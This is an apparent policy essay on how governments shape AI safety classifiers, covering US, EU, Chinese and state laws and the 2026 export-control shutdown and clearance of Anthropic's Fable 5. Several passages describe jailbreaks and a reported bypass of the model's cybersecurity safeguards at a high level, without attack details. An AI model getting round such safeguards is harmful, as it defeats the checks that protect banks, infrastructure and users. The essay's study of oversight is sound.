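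Governments already have some influence over these lists. OpenAI limited the June preview of GPT-5.6 to partners whose participation it had disclosed to the US government. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with US officials, who may know better than Anthropic whether a team really has authority to test an American power grid. But if a Japanese grid operator applies for access to test its own network, the US government will take part in reviewing a foreign company's application.

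## What government approval of a classifier can mean

Governments can influence the classifiers themselves as well as the lists of verified users. Their involvement can range from only reading what a company has published about its classifier to building the classifier and ordering the company to run it. People might call either of these government approval, although in several of the possible arrangements no official approves anything.

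The arrangements differ mainly in who decides which subjects the classifier covers, where to draw the line between allowed and refused requests within each subject, and how many errors of each kind to tolerate. The government's role grows from the top of the table to the bottom.

| Arrangement | Who picks the subjects | Who draws the line | Who sets the tolerated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes its own standard | Developer | Developer | Developer |
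| The government tests the classifier but has no veto | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| The law requires adequate safeguards | The law, in broad terms | Developer, but a regulator can object | Developer, but a regulator can object |
| Every classifier must meet a numerical standard | Government | Government in general terms, and whoever writes the test questions in detail | Government |
| An official must approve each classifier before release | Developer proposes, government accepts or refuses | Developer proposes, government accepts or refuses | Developer proposes, government accepts or refuses |
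| The state supplies the classifier | Government | Government | Government |

The order is approximate. A very lenient numerical standard might restrict a developer less than a strictly enforced duty to have adequate safeguards.

### Publishing the developer's own standard

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish their own safety rules and follow them. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, they must explain how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and what protections they then apply. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and any general restrictions on how people may use the model.

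New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the act requires the same framework and reports as California's law, and both laws count a frontier developer as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Neither law requires a developer to use a classifier or limits how many harmful requests a classifier may miss and how many legitimate ones it may block.

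The laws do define the risks that developers must discuss. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It includes expert-level help with biological or chemical weapons, but includes a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The definition therefore seems to exclude a cyberattack in which a criminal directs every step with a model's help, even though Fable's cybersecurity classifier is partly meant to stop such attacks.

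The definition also excludes information that people can already get in similar form, unless the source is another AI model. So if two developers offer the same dangerous help, neither can excuse itself by pointing to the other.

The laws mainly hold developers to their own promises. If a large developer breaks its own framework, New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's limit is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer large enough to qualify. The penalties give developers a reason to promise little, because a violation is much easier to prove against a published maximum error rate than against a promise of "appropriate safeguards."

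New York adds a requirement that resembles a licence. A large developer may not deploy a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement only identifies the company and lists its addresses, main owners and contacts, so an official could accept it without learning anything about the classifier.

Disclosure can still give governments evidence for stronger rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to learn about AI risks before committing to policies that might soon be out of date. The most useful evidence about the classifier trade-off would be how often classifiers block legitimate requests and how often they miss harmful ones, but neither law explicitly requires developers to report these rates. Morrison Foerster notes that New York's new oversight office may add reporting requirements. The office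 could perhaps ask developers how many legitimate requests they block in each field. A virology student could then compare developers but would still have no legal right to an answer.

### Government testing without a veto

A published framework can't show whether a classifier works. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) have both tested Anthropic's classifiers directly.

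Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary tests of several versions of its constitutional classifiers, before and after release. Anthropic gave the government testers models with and without safeguards, internal documents and direct access to the classifiers' scores. The testers found a range of weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks, and one weakness led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards rather than just patch the flaw. An outsider in a bug bounty would rarely have so much information, so these tests are probably better at finding serious weaknesses.

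Anthropic also gave the testers its detailed rules about which requests to block, so they were mainly checking how well the classifiers enforced Anthropic's standard. They also questioned the company's assumptions about attackers, and this may have influenced the standard itself, but Anthropic could reject their advice and release the model anyway.

Anthropic's account covers only harmful requests that got through. If testers report only those, their reports will only give the developer reasons to tighten the classifier. The same testers could also try a few thousand ordinary questions from nurses and system administrators. This would require no secret knowledge and would show how many more of these questions the classifier blocks each time the developer tightens it.

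Voluntary testing also depends on the company's continued cooperation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving AISI early access, although comparable American organisations had it. Anthropic did not publicly explain why.

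Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites a US official who called this "our policy with every new frontier model". Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) says the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites an 11 October report that the administration had dropped the request, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

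TNW quotes the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex, who says that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law could make early access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it couldn't stop the US government from forbidding an American company to share its model. Britain might then have to choose between an untested model and no model.

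### A duty to have adequate safeguards

A government can also require safeguards to be good enough and let the developer decide how to achieve that. The EU AI Act takes roughly this approach to the most capable general-purpose models. It requires their developers to assess and reduce serious risks, but does not require official approval of a model's classifier before release.

These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate or punish violations until 2 August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require the developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). For a company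 with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, far more than California or New York could seek for a single violation.

The law names the risks only broadly, so somebody has to decide what counts as adequate for a particular classifier. Developers who sign a voluntary Code of Practice are presumed to comply with the law. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the Code leaves many of the important judgements to developers. For example, they are asked to justify the level of risk they accept, but they can decide what counts as a good justification.

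Martino Lena gives the example of refusals in OpenAI's capability tests of GPT-6 Astra. The model sometimes declined a dangerous task, which could mean that it was unable to do the task or only unwilling. OpenAI counted these refusals as successes, in effect assuming that the model could have done the task. This was a cautious choice, because it risks overstating what the model can do to avoid missing a real danger. Lena considers the choice defensible, but objects that the system card doesn't distinguish it from a technical decision. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points where developers have to make such judgements. Developers would still make each choice themselves, but they would disclose it.

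Her proposal would suit classifiers well. A developer could be required to state how much harm it assumes a missed request would cause, how heavily it weighs a wrongful block, and what threshold it chose. If two companies assumed very different figures for the same kind of weapon, the AI Office could ask them why.

The duty is still likely to lead mostly to stricter filters. The AI Office could order Anthropic to improve Fable's cybersecurity classifier if it missed too many attacks, but a duty to reduce risk seems less likely to help medical students if the biology classifier blocked too many of them. Although a regulator could weigh the lost benefits when deciding what is adequate, the developer would face little risk of enforcement for blocking too much.

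### China's limits on both kinds of error

China's standard for generative AI services limits wrongful refusals as well as failures to refuse. The first version, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), came from the country's national cybersecurity standards committee. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, explains that it sets out how to carry out the security assessment required by China's rules on generative AI. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed in April 2025 and took effect that November. Both versions have the same three tests of a model's answers:

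| Test | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at most 5% |
| Content of the answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% contain none of 31 listed risks |

These tests measure all of a service's refusals, whether they come from the model's training or a separate filter. The same limits could apply to a classifier.

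If a government limited only how many legitimate questions a classifier blocks, or only how many harmful ones it misses, a company could meet the limit just by moving the blocking threshold. Limits on both prevent this. Suppose a classifier must catch 95% of harmful questions, but can do so only by blocking 20% of legitimate ones, which is more than the rules allow. No threshold will let it pass, so the company has to build a more accurate classifier.

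A 5% limit applied to biology would have ruled out the filter Fable 5 launched with, which blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic would have had to accept more risk or delay the whole model. A two-sided standard therefore needs a rule for cases where no available classifier can meet it.

The figures in China's test would be poor targets for a weapons classifier. If an attacker has an independent 5% chance of success on each attempt, 14 attempts give better than even odds of at least one success. On a service with 10 million requests a day, wrongly refusing 5% of legitimate requests would mean about 500,000 refusals a day, ten times as many as in the earlier worked example. The test's questions are supposed to concern sensitive subjects, so it may produce more refusals than ordinary use would, and nobody can convert a 5% result on it into a rate for real users.

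Passing also depends partly on luck, because the sample is small. A model that refuses 93% of the forbidden questions in the long run would still refuse at least 95% of a random sample of 300 about one time in ten. A company that could redraw the sample until its model passed would need about ten attempts on average.

#### Which subjects the state chose

The questions a model should refuse have to cover 17 risks, with at least 20 questions on each. Eight of the risks are violations of "socialist core values", including terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography, promoting separatism, harming the national image and inciting people to overthrow the socialist system. The other nine are forms of discrimination. The 2024 version tells companies to watch for the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons, but neither version lists these separately among its 31 risks. The refusal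 test therefore covers very different subjects from those covered by Anthropic's classifiers.

The questions that a model should not refuse have to cover China's political system, beliefs, image, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as its culture and geography, and personal characteristics such as gender and age. A company therefore can't comply by refusing every question about Chinese history. If a user asks about a failed economic policy of the 1950s, the model may have to answer, but the content test penalises an answer that harms the national image. Together, the tests regulate both whether the model answers political questions and what it says.

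The same method would work for almost any list of subjects. A government could replace separatism with nerve agents, or nerve agents with separatism, and keep the question banks, the samples and both limits. China's list ends its political section with any "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations", so the state can prohibit more content without revising the standard. China's choices show that a limit on wrongful refusals can't prevent political censorship, although they don't show that another government would censor political speech. Any protection has to come from rules about which subjects a government may choose.

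#### What the companies still decide

Chinese companies still have some influence over which questions their models refuse. The general rule is to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or obviously intended to draw out illegal or unhealthy information, and to answer all others. Each company writes its own question banks and should update them at least monthly. A company that wanted to pass easily could fill the geography section with questions about the longest river in China, which no model would refuse. The test is demanding only if somebody checks the questions or the authorities use their own.

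Under the 2024 version, a company can assess itself or hire an outside firm, and it submits the results when it registers its service. The holders of at least three senior positions, including the company's legal representative, must sign an internal assessment. A company that misses a requirement can explain why and show that another measure is equally effective. Companies including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft the new national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

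The new version moved the 95% and 5% figures into an appendix marked "for reference". Its main text still contains the rule on which questions to refuse and the 90% requirement for the content of answers. "GB/T" also means the standard is recommended, not compulsory. Officials who review a company's registration may still expect it to meet the figures, but the figures are less clearly binding than they seem when stated alone.

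The 2025 version of the standard also lets each company choose how many times a user must enter illegal or unhealthy information before facing measures such as suspension. The 2024 version called for these measures after three times in a row or five times in a day.

### Approval of a particular classifier before release

If approval is required before release, a developer submits a specific classifier and can't offer the model until an official accepts it. The US government's clearance of Fable 5 had much the same effect, although the model had already been public for three days and the government acted through export restrictions, not a general licensing system.

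An official can approve or reject a classifier without publishing a numerical standard. Suppose a developer proposes a threshold, the official says too much gets through, and the developer keeps lowering the threshold until the official agrees. The official has then largely decided how much error to tolerate, perhaps without estimating the harm done by missing a dangerous request or blocking a legitimate one. Outsiders would know only that the model had passed, unless the government published the rejected and accepted versions with their error rates. They could then work out roughly what trade-off it had made.

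In an individual review, an official can consider how quickly the developer closes attackers' accounts, whether a weaker model will answer blocked requests, and whether a newly discovered jailbreak works on a whole class of weapons. A fixed test of 500 questions would miss much of this. But under individual review, two developers with equally good classifiers may get different decisions and have no published rule to appeal to.

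An approval scheme also has to account for frequent changes to classifiers. Anthropic changed Fable's classifiers in July, August and September. If every version had needed approval, the August change that unblocked everyday health questions would have had to wait for an official's decision. But if approval covered all later versions automatically, a developer could loosen its classifier the day after it was approved.

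A government could let developers make smaller changes without new approval, as long as they repeated an agreed set of tests and stayed within limits on both kinds of error. Only larger changes would need new approval. China's standard already calls for companies to reassess their models internally after important updates. California requires a new public report when a developer substantially modifies a model, but leaves the developer to explain in its own framework what counts as substantial.

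Private testers could do some of the checking. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI help set requirements for firms that evaluate AI for critical infrastructure, and that Britain's national accreditation body certify the firms that meet them. This is fairly close to state certification of classifiers, but the accreditation body would certify the tester rather than the classifier. The government would still have to decide whether a good report from a certified firm was enough for release, and what the firm should count as an error.

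### A classifier supplied by the state

A government could also write the rules, train the classifier, choose the threshold and require every developer to use the result. None of the laws and standards described here goes this far. China's standard recommends that companies keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it every week, but each company compiles its own.

A state classifier could help small developers that can't afford to build a good one. It could also draw on secret intelligence about which pathogens or attack methods are most dangerous, without officials having to give developers a list. But anyone who could query the classifier repeatedly could learn much of what it blocks.

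A single classifier would also be hard to use with every model. The Anthropic design that needs the least computing relies on a probe, which developers would have to train separately for each model. A shared classifier would probably have to work from the text alone, which took about eight times as much computing in Anthropic's tests.

If all developers used the same classifier, an attacker who found a universal jailbreak for it could use the same method on every developer's model, unless the developers had added defences of their own. Users would also face the same wrongful blocks at every company. A student who couldn't get an answer about growing a vaccine virus would gain nothing by switching to a rival, and only the government could correct the mistake.

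Governments can supply the test and let developers build the classifier. AISI already gives away Inspect, a software framework for evaluating models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri say several other national institutes use it. A government could use a tool like this to run its own confidential questions, including harmless ones that a good classifier should allow. The government would decide what the test measured, and developers could still compete to build the classifier that made the fewest mistakes.

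## How the US government came to review Fable 5's classifiers

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up voluntary testing of frontier models and explicitly created no licensing requirement for them. Ten days later his administration imposed export controls that forced Fable 5 offline, and the model returned only after Anthropic added a stricter classifier. The order and Anthropic's statements are public, and reporters have seen or quoted the government's letters. Much of the rest of this account, particularly the officials' side, comes from unnamed sources in press reports.

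### A voluntary order about capabilities

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several departments 60 days to prepare two things, one of which was a classified set of benchmarks for measuring a model's skill at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the benchmarks to decide whether a model counted as a "covered frontier model".

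The other was a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a company could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

The same section of the order ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Agencies therefore can't use this section to impose such a requirement, but the section doesn't limit their powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department soon used one of those powers.

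The order also addresses models' capabilities rather than their refusals. It doesn't mention classifiers or jailbreaks, and its benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so it gave officials no particular role in deciding how much biology Fable should block. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order left "covered frontier model" undefined and that a voluntary review could miss risks if major developers stayed out. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, notes that the order has no penalties for staying out, but companies that do might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts.

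Anthropic launched Fable 5 one week into the 60 days, before the framework existed. Administration officials still complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that the company had failed to "honor" the order. Sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* say the government had told Anthropic that its release would be the first test case. Since there was no procedure to follow yet, officials may have meant that Anthropic should treat their concerns as seriously as if the framework were in place.

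### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, give the fullest account of how the government became involved. Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable's cybersecurity safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass during a call with White House officials arranged for another purpose. The officials suggested that he speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the danger to banks. Jassy told Bessent about the bypass and said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every frontier model, including those of other companies.

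Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so officials had little reason to dismiss the report as an attack by a competitor.

The next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the model. At 5:21 pm, the company received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Such letters privately notify a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. According to Just Security, a legal and policy journal, the government has used them before, often for dealings with particular parties who may be involved in weapons programmes, but never this broadly. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, identifies the legal basis as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, though whether that law allows the order is disputed.

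Under export law, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology counts as an export, even inside the United States. The letter therefore applied to a German customer in Berlin, a German student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, it had taken both models offline for everyone by 10 pm.

Formally, this restricted who could use the models but set no condition on what Fable refused. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a bypass. Officials used calls and meetings to press for better safeguards, which is one reason outsiders know so little about the standard they applied.

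In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said other agencies had not reviewed the letter because the law did not require it, and that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, was responsible for assessing models. A phone call could have prompted a real evaluation, but Lutnick's letter arrived about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent, so any study of this particular bypass must have been quick.

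### What each side says happened

Officials and people close to Anthropic gave reporters conflicting accounts of the launch and of the calls on 12 June.

| Question | Administration officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the government agree to the release? | They tried to get Anthropic to pause it and failed | The government explicitly approved it |
| How serious was the bypass? | It opened the full cyber abilities of the stronger model | It exposed nothing that other public models couldn't do |
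| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Yes, although officials begged for hours | No. Officials gave no details, only a deadline for withdrawing the model |
| Was the chief executive, Dario Amodei, available? | The company said he was at a wellness retreat | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch within 15 minutes |

Some of these accounts could be compatible. The official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* doesn't make clear when the administration asked for a pause. If the administration asked only on 12 June, it could have approved the launch a few days earlier.

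The disagreement about the bypass matters more. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found the workaround. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same software flaws as Fable, and even much weaker models reproduced the exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris's account of Amazon's paper is also much less alarming than the officials'. On the public evidence, Anthropic's account of what Amazon found is more convincing. Moussouris doesn't cover the other five companies' findings, and Fox Business gives no details of them.

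Officials also had reasons to act quickly, whoever was telling the truth about the phone calls. Anthropic had said for two months that Mythos-class models were too dangerous to release generally without strong safeguards, so a reported hole in Fable's safeguards was serious by the company's own account. According to Fortune (2026), White House adviser David Sacks called the source of the report a highly credible partner of both sides. Officials couldn't be sure within a few hours how far the hole extended. Anthropic could restore the model later if they were wrong to withdraw it, but nobody could undo a successful attack on a bank.

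Sacks said that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and that the administration then acted reluctantly. A senior White House official quoted by Politico called the controls "a last resort", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Another official told Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway. Anthropic had indeed said at the launch that it probably couldn't rule out jailbreaks, but every other frontier model on the market was also released with its developer knowing that a jailbreak was possible, and the government didn't impose controls on those models.

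Anthropic argued on 12 June that other models on sale could do the same work, but this did not persuade officials. The security executives later made the same argument in their open letter.

### Reasons that no classifier could remove

Some of the reasons officials gave had little to do with the accuracy of Fable's classifiers. One official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. On that reasoning, even a perfect fix for Amazon's bypass would not have been enough to end the lockdown.

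Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports another motive, a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The dispute had started several weeks earlier. Herrera and Nolan write that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, many of them abroad, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. News reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. A person close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a global telecoms firm when the government asked.

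The NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite. Amazon's report may therefore have affected the timing more than the outcome.

Relations between Anthropic and the government were also bad. In March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over limits on military use of its models. A White House official told Axios that this was completely unrelated to the export controls. In the same article, another official said of Anthropic, "They screwed us", and a person familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that the solution might be a change of attitude that left everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy", which is not a standard any developer can design a classifier to meet.

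Outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered. Officials who mainly feared the bypass would have wanted a better classifier, while those who mainly feared Chinese access to Mythos would have cared more about the list of approved users.

### The demand for safeguards that nobody can bypass

Herrera and Nolan also write, citing press accounts, that officials insisted on safeguards for Fable that users could not bypass. No named official has made this demand on the record, and Axios describes it only as one option. Officials might have meant the demand literally, or they might have wanted a fix for the reported technique and worded it badly.

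Nobody can guarantee that a classifier will resist every attack, so the demand, taken literally, would have kept Fable offline indefinitely. Anthropic warned on 12 June that applying such a standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The administration eventually accepted less than it had demanded.

### The settlement of 30 June

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by 14 June, but the talks had stalled by 16 June. On 18 June Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a joint method for judging how dangerous a jailbreak is. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction.

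On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", the group of more than 100 American organisations. Mythos 5 returned four days before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. Officials could check a list of the power companies and security firms that would use Mythos, but anyone could sign up for Fable, so they had to rely on its classifiers.

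A second letter, dated 30 June, withdrew the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said that in the remaining cases the model might give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. It acknowledged that the classifier would also interrupt routine coding more often.

The 99% figure applies to one known technique, which Anthropic considered harmless. It doesn't measure how many other attacks the new classifier would stop, and a classifier trained against one technique could miss a variation of it. Anthropic also gave no figure for how many more harmless requests the classifier would block, so the public doesn't know how much the change affected programmers.

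CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic gives no test results. If its account is accurate, it is evidence that Fable's safeguards are good in general, but it doesn't explain why the government needed the new classifier, since the testers thought highly of the old one too.

Anthropic's agreement to the change is also weak evidence that the company thought the new balance was right. In June, Anthropic had to choose between more wrongful blocks and having no Fable 5 to sell, while it was preparing to list its shares and rivals were still selling their models. Under that pressure, a company might agree to interrupt many debugging sessions even if it thought this prevented almost no harm.

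Anthropic also promised designated officials early access to "both the models and the safeguards that accompany them" for models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security. The executive order had mentioned access only to models. Anthropic further agreed to report significant jailbreaks, share new safeguards for independent testing, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. These commitments made testing the classifiers before release a regular part of its dealings with the government.

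### What the government approved

Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's announcement that his department had worked closely with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". His legal notice was more limited, withdrawing the licence requirement after an evaluation of the "diversion risks" the models now presented. In export control, diversion means that a product reaches people who aren't supposed to have it.

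The Commerce Department cleared Fable 5 after a review that included tests of its safeguards, and the Commerce Secretary described the clearance as an approval. The government published no threshold, error rate or other criterion that the classifiers had to meet. Fox Business noted on the day of the clearance that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

The review affected how much Fable refused. According to Anthropic, the technique had only reached the safety margin, so the new classifier enforced that margin more strictly. In effect, the government influenced how much error was tolerated without publicly changing which subjects were forbidden or where the line fell within any of them.

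Several important points remain unknown:

- whether officials asked how many legitimate requests the new classifier would block
- whether they considered the biology and chemistry classifiers at all
- whether the clearance applied to later versions of the classifiers

The last question began to matter in practice within weeks, because Anthropic loosened the biology filter in August and the cybersecurity filter in September. If officials had approved one specific set of classifiers, that set was out of date after about five weeks. According to the website Noqta, Lutnick warned in his letter that the controls could return. If that is right, Anthropic could change its classifiers but had to guess which changes would bring the controls back.

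### GPT-5.6 needed only a request

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 got its partial clearance, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview instead of the general launch it had planned. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and was starting with a small group at the government's request. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with the government to make GPT-5.6 generally available as fast as it could.

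Accounts differ on the US government's role in choosing the first users. Wingrove and Metz write that the government approved them, and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes them as vetted by the government. OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government. That could mean it sent officials a list for information and kept the decision itself, or that it waited for their agreement, which would have given them a veto.

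On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The limited period had lasted 12 days. Neither OpenAI's quoted explanation nor Altman's post mentioned a fault in the model's safeguards, so this case is weaker evidence than Fable's that officials were reviewing classifiers. They may have wanted time to test what the model could do, or to let defenders use it first, as the executive order envisaged.

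### The August framework

The administration presented its finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House on 4 August. Companies had already seen a draft and sent back changes. The companies at the meeting agreed to the framework, but the administration did not plan to publish it, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. They could not scan or photograph the final text, so they were relying on memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*.

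The public knows about the framework's contents from people briefed on them. They told Axios, in *Inside Trump's AI framework*, that a covered model is one that is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. One source told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies "you know what I mean".

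Developers can submit a covered model for up to 30 days before release, preferably in nearly finished form. Various officials, not one agency, conduct the review. During that time, the model stays in a high-security environment, detailed logs record who uses it, and the developer's own employees have limited access. If these limits applied to the people who build the model's classifiers, they could slow repairs that officials requested. Officials would presumably allow an exception, but the reports don't mention one.

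The reported contents set no limit on how many harmful requests a classifier may miss or how many legitimate ones it may block. Axios also found no procedure for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before release.

#### Why the exclusion of open models matters

Anyone can download and run an open model, and they can leave out any separate classifier. A closed model stays on the developer's computers, where the developer can filter every request. The framework therefore covers closed models, for which a classifier can work, and leaves out open ones, for which it mostly can't. This makes some sense because officials can't ask for a better filter on software that thousands of people already have on their own machines. But they could still test an open model before its release, when a review would be most useful because nobody can recall the model afterwards.

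The exclusion also leaves substitutes available, such as Kimi K2.7, the open Chinese model that matched Fable's findings in Anthropic's tests. But a voluntary American framework could do little about a Chinese developer even if it covered open models.

Nolan reports that some smaller American developers instead fear customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval, even though open models avoid the delay of a review. Both effects are plausible, and the reports so far don't show which is larger.

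#### Secrecy and the lawsuit

The government has good reasons to keep the benchmarks secret. Publishing them might reveal which attacks it fears most, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. These reasons apply much less to the rest of the framework. Attackers would gain little from knowing who conducts a review, how long it lasts, what the developer can do if it disagrees, and how officials weigh the wrongful blocking of legitimate requests.

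Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stronger AI rules, objected that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". They presumably disagree about how strict the rules should be, but both would need to see the text to argue for their positions.

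Within a month, several agencies faced a lawsuit amid allegations that the administration could be using the framework to hide manipulation and corruption, as Hale (2026) reported on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued*. The advocacy group Protect Democracy criticised how little the agencies had revealed about their tests. The allegations concern what the administration could do in secret and aren't evidence that anyone has abused the reviews. But without a public text or record of decisions, the administration can't easily show that it treats companies alike. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

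### Releases since September

The administration evidently kept testing new models before their release, since in September it wanted to finish its own tests before British testers got access. But the reports of that dispute don't show whether officials asked for changes to a classifier or could have stopped a release.

The process was still unclear to the companies in it. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's highest level of cybersecurity risk. Around the time of its release, sources told Axios they didn't know how to contact the government about a review, who would see the models, or how to tell whether a model was covered. The White House replied that it was still working with industry to put the framework into practice.

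Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Its June commitments would have given officials early access to the models and their classifiers if the models materially advanced capabilities relevant to national security. It is unclear how much officials influenced Fable 5.2's classifiers, if at all. Google restricted the launch of Gemini 4 Argon, but that doesn't prove the government intervened, since Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview before the executive order existed.

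### Voluntary testing or licensing?

The US testing programme is officially voluntary. Critics call it de facto licensing, meaning that companies need permission in practice even though no law generally requires it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the programme in nearly the same terms as the Center for American Progress, although the two organisations usually disagree about regulation.

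The three cases differ in how closely they resemble a licence:

| | Fable 5, 12–30 June | GPT-5.6, 26 June–8 July | August framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer legally need permission? | Yes, to give foreign nationals access | No such order is known | No |
| Did officials delay general access? | Yes | Yes, by request | Up to 30 days if the developer takes part |
| What could happen if the developer ignored them? | Civil and criminal penalties | Not stated | Possibly new export controls |
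| Did the government publish its criteria? | No | No | No |

Fable was literally subject to "licensing" for 18 days, although the licence concerned exports. For GPT-5.6, the evidence of licensing is indirect. OpenAI might have agreed to a short preview even without a threat, as developers had cooperated with government testers for nearly two years. But it had just watched a competitor lose its best product in an evening, and its motive is hard to infer from its compliance because companies behave much the same whether they comply willingly or out of fear.

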